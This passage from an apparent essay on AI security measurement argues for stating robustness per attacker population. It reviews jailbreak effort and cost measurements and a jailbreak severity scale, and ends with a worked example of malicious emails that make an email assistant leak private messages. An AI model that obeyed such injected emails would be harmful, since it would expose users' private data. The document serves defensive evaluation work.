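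The strongest argument against stating robustness per population is that a developer doesn't know what each customer's attackers want. A bank may worry about a single forged payment, and an advertising company about a mass leak. A population statement suited to one would be useless to the other. If the developer publishes a result for each input or scenario, with the number of attempts it took, every customer can calculate the figure they need. If a new version makes every input harder to attack, it improves the outcome against every kind of attacker, so a researcher comparing methods may never need to mention populations.

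Much of this is right, and it is a good reason to keep using robust accuracy for training and for comparing methods. But the argument about customers depends on developers publishing results for each input, and they usually publish the average. An average can improve while the easiest targets get easier, which hurts a customer whose attacker needs only one success. Results for each input also can't show whether one attack breaks many targets, unless the tester ran the same attack on all of them.

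Publishing more results wouldn't always require more testing because, as Maple and colleagues note, anyone who reports the best version of an attack must already have the results for the others. The developer of a deployed product could publish those results with a few population statements for common kinds of attacker, which would give more information than a single figure.

### Could machine learning have a multi-user proof?

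Everything so far concerns measurements. A multi-user proof would need a precisely defined game and a very small upper bound on an attacker's chance of success against one target. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines such a game for classifiers.

1. The referee draws training examples, trains a classifier and draws a new input x.
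2. The attacker receives x and can ask the classifier to label other inputs.
3. The attacker returns an altered input x′, and wins if it is close enough to x and the classifier gets it wrong.

The classifier is computationally robust if no attacker with realistic computing time wins much more often than some base rate. Robust accuracy is stricter because it also counts harmful changes that nobody could find.

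Garg and colleagues then construct a learning task in which harmful changes exist but are infeasible to find. They start with an ordinary classifier that an attacker can fool and attach a digital signature to each input. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can produce it. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid. An attacker who alters the input has to forge a new signature, which is infeasible without the secret key. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find a valid signature by trying every possible one.

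If the whole task used one key pair, whoever trains the classifier would need to receive the public key separately from the examples. Garg and colleagues therefore generate a new pair for every input and attach the public key to the input. An attacker could try to replace that key with their own, so the construction stores it in an error-correcting code, which makes replacing it require more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

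Garg and colleagues study one input at a time, but their design suits the proofs that cryptographers use for many users. Every input has its own independent keys, and anyone can generate more inputs of the same kind. An attacker against one input could therefore create the other U − 1 inputs itself, as in the hybrid argument. The probability of a forgery on at least one of U inputs would then be at most U times the probability for a single input. If the probability for a single input is 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound for a trillion inputs is about 2⁻⁸⁸.

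That limit covers only forgeries, not the classifier's ordinary mistakes. A classifier that mislabels 5% of unaltered inputs will get at least one of a hundred wrong 99.4% of the time, even without an attacker. Signatures also help only when a trusted source, such as a camera that signs its own photographs, creates the input. They don't make an email from a stranger safe to read, because the stranger can sign it too.

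Garg and colleagues call it an open question whether practical tasks such as image recognition could benefit from computational hardness. They also proved that if attackers with realistic computing power do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, and anyone can efficiently generate inputs for it, then there must be a source of problems that have solutions nobody can feasibly find. A guarantee that relies on attackers' limited computing power therefore needs a hard problem behind it. A chatbot's training isn't known to provide one, and testers keep finding prompts that get past it.

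Watermarking also relies on a secret key. The developer uses the key to influence a model's choice of words in a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) extends this to many users. Its schemes can trace a long enough passage to the user who generated it, even if users choose their prompts in response to earlier outputs or work together. The proof relies on users not having the key. It concerns where a text came from, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks or injected instructions.

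### Measures that go part of the way

Some testers already measure how widely an attack works or how much effort it takes to develop. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests to a given model. The institute has found one for every system it has tested. It also compared two leading systems released six months apart. Getting answers about biological misuse took ten minutes on the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours on the later one, which required a new attack.

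The time needed to find a jailbreak reflects an attacker's effort better than a success rate does, because the jailbreak can be reused. If someone spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and then uses it for a thousand requests, the search takes about 25 seconds per request. The time varied greatly between developers and between types of request on the same model, so a figure for biology doesn't describe the whole product. It also measures only the first discovery, and anyone who later finds the jailbreak online can use it in minutes.

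*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the cost in dollars. Its testers looked for a reliable way to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. They found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each for less than $300, but found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A price can be used directly in Herley's comparison of costs and gains. It is also useful when an attacker can use any of the four models, because the cheapest one then matters most.

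In 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores.

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? A score of zero here ends the assessment at CJS-0.
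- On how many different targets, tasks or types of attack does the same technique work? A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it? A public technique gets the full score.

The assessor can raise the resulting level, for instance if there is no quick way to fix the problem, but can't lower it.

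The question about breadth makes the rating depend partly on reuse. Anthropic's report on redeploying Fable 5 likewise separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the time, but has also written that somebody will probably find one eventually.

Breadth on this scale counts tasks, not users or models, so a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models can score the same as one that works only on Fable 5. Because the scores are added, a jailbreak that scores 2 for capability and 1 for breadth gets the same total as one that scores 1 for capability and 2 for breadth, although they suit different attackers. The scale rates jailbreaks that have already been found, whereas stating robustness per population requires estimating how likely an attacker is to find one.

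One of Anthropic's examples shows why such claims should include a date. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell, a severe software flaw, would have rated highly in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

### A population statement for an email assistant

A hypothetical company offers an assistant that reads and sends email for 200,000 people. Its testers develop 600 malicious emails on their own accounts, then try each one in the same 200 simulated inboxes, sampled to match real users' settings and permissions. Of the 120,000 attempts, 84 succeed, so the company could report an ASR of 0.07%.

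Those 84 successes come from only six emails. One works in 60 inboxes, and the others work in 10, 6, 4, 3 and 1. The company decides to make a statement about attackers who want to rob many users at once.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Targets | The inboxes of all 200,000 users, represented by 200 simulated ones |
| Attacker's access | An ordinary account to practise on, but no copy of the model |
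| Attacker's total budget | 100 different emails, each sent to as many as 15,000 users |
| Success on one target | The assistant sends a private message to an outsider without the user's approval |
| How many must fall | At least 10% of the users who receive the same email |
| Defender's response | The company blocks a malicious email within 30 minutes, during which an attacker can send 500 a minute |
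| Evidence | 600 emails in 200 inboxes, tested in November 2026 on the version then on sale |
| Chance that the attacker succeeds | 15%, and at most 55% with 95% confidence |
| Weakest target | An inbox in which four of the 600 emails worked |

The 15% comes from the one email in 600 that broke at least 10% of the inboxes. An attacker with 100 emails of the same quality as those tested has a 1 − (1 − 1/600)¹⁰⁰ chance of having at least one that reaches that threshold. The upper limit is much higher because the estimate relies on a single email. An email as good as the best one in the test would work on about 30% of the 15,000 people who receive it before the company blocks it, or about 4,500 people.

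The company can use the same test for customers who fear other attackers. Each attacker below has 100 emails.

| Attacker's goal | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break one randomly chosen inbox | at most 7% |
| Break at least 10% of the inboxes that receive one email | 15% |
| Break the weakest inbox in the test | 49% |
| Break any one of the 200 inboxes | 63% |

The 49% may be too high for that inbox, because the weakest of 200 inboxes probably did badly partly by chance. The company should test it again with new emails. The 63% is too low for the full population, since an email that fails in all 200 simulated inboxes could still work on some of the 200,000 real ones. All four figures depend on the assumption that attackers are no better at writing these emails than the company's testers.
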